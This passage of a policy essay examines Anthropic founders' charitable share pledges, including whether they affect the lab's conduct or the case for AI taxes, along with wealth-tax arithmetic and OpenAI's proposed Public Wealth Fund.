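In the last row, the founder has little personal reason and no charitable reason to resist the delay. The Anthropic founders are in the middle row, where the money for good causes still depends on the share price. An early gift would make them freer to be cautious if the recipients sold the stock, but a fund that kept its Anthropic shares would leave them with the same conflict.

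Evidence on how pledges affect a lab's conduct is scarce. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research. The founders had already pledged 80% of their wealth by then. Companies are likely to emphasize ambition in filings meant for investors, so this one is weaker evidence of the founders' private views. Still, the pledge did not stop Anthropic from planning to race.

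Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI, yet the company competed as hard as its rivals and gave up its profit cap to raise money. A chief executive with no shares can still want to win, because success brings status and power, and because investors and staff expect it. Founders who think their lab is safer than its rivals have another reason to stay ahead. Giving away shares affects none of these motives, so it would probably change a lab's conduct only slightly.

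### Do pledges weaken the case for taxes?

A generous promise can make compulsory measures seem less urgent. According to Huamani, President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that he would meet the heads of AI companies to discuss "giving back something to the public", and predicted that it would make AI very popular. If politicians come to see voluntary gifts as the public's share, companies could gain goodwill and avoid a tax.

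Amodei, however, has called for taxes on AI companies or capital gains as well as making the pledge. His support makes it harder for other executives to dismiss such taxes as hostile to the industry.

But the taxes are much vaguer than the pledge. Amodei has so far put a number only on his pledge, which he can withdraw. Neither he nor Anthropic gave a tax rate in the proposals that Huamani describes. Anthropic's plan sets out responses to unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, and reserves basic income and shared company equity for the last. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time. Anthropic has also put its lobbying money into Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and not for tax reform.

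Keeping the pledges would also reduce tax revenue. If the founders sold the pledged shares as California residents, they would owe roughly $41 billion in capital gains tax. If they left the shares to their heirs, estate tax at 40% could take about $45 billion, though rich families often avoid much of it. The founders would avoid both taxes by donating the shares, so the public would in effect pay for more than a third of the $112 billion gift without deciding how the money is spent.

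A wealth tax, by contrast, could make the founders more likely to keep their pledges. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an annual tax of 2% on fortunes between $50 million and $1 billion and 3% on anything above that. A founder with $20 billion would owe about $589 million a year, or about $109 million after giving away 80%. The founders have not set themselves a deadline for giving, but the tax would make delay expensive. A founder who sold stock every year to pay a 3% tax would lose about 46% of the pledged shares over 20 years.

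The tax would bring the government some money and push founders to give away the rest sooner, so people who want taxes and people who want binding pledges are less opposed than they seem. The tax has the usual drawbacks, such as founders moving abroad and the difficulty of valuing private companies, although a listed stock like Anthropic's is easy to value.

Neither the pledges nor the fund could replace government support if AI destroyed jobs on a large scale. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $260 billion a month. All of Anthropic's commitments together would cover less than one month.

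### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a different way to share the gains. Its Public Wealth Fund would invest long-term in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI. The returns could go directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Alaska has similarly paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982.

EconoTimes reports that the paper leaves open where the money would come from. That is the most important question, because the public would gain far less if the government bought the shares at market price than if companies handed them over. Altman has since discussed versions of public ownership with lawmakers from both parties. He and Sanders talked about companies contributing their own stock, which would cost OpenAI's shareholders something.

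The fund would have to be enormous to matter to an ordinary household. It would need $8.5 trillion to pay 340 million Americans $1,000 each a year from a 4% return. If it owned every share of Anthropic and OpenAI at today's values, it could pay each person about $280 a year. Supporters can answer that these companies may become many times more valuable, and that people would most need the money if that happened.

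With a public fund, unlike the founders' pledge, Congress could write the payments into law so that no founder could withdraw them, and voters could replace the politicians in charge. The fund would still share one of the pledge's weaknesses. Citizens who received a dividend from AI companies would gain when those companies' profits rose, and might become less willing to support rules that slowed the companies down. A fund with investments across the whole economy would give them less of that incentive than one that held only AI shares.
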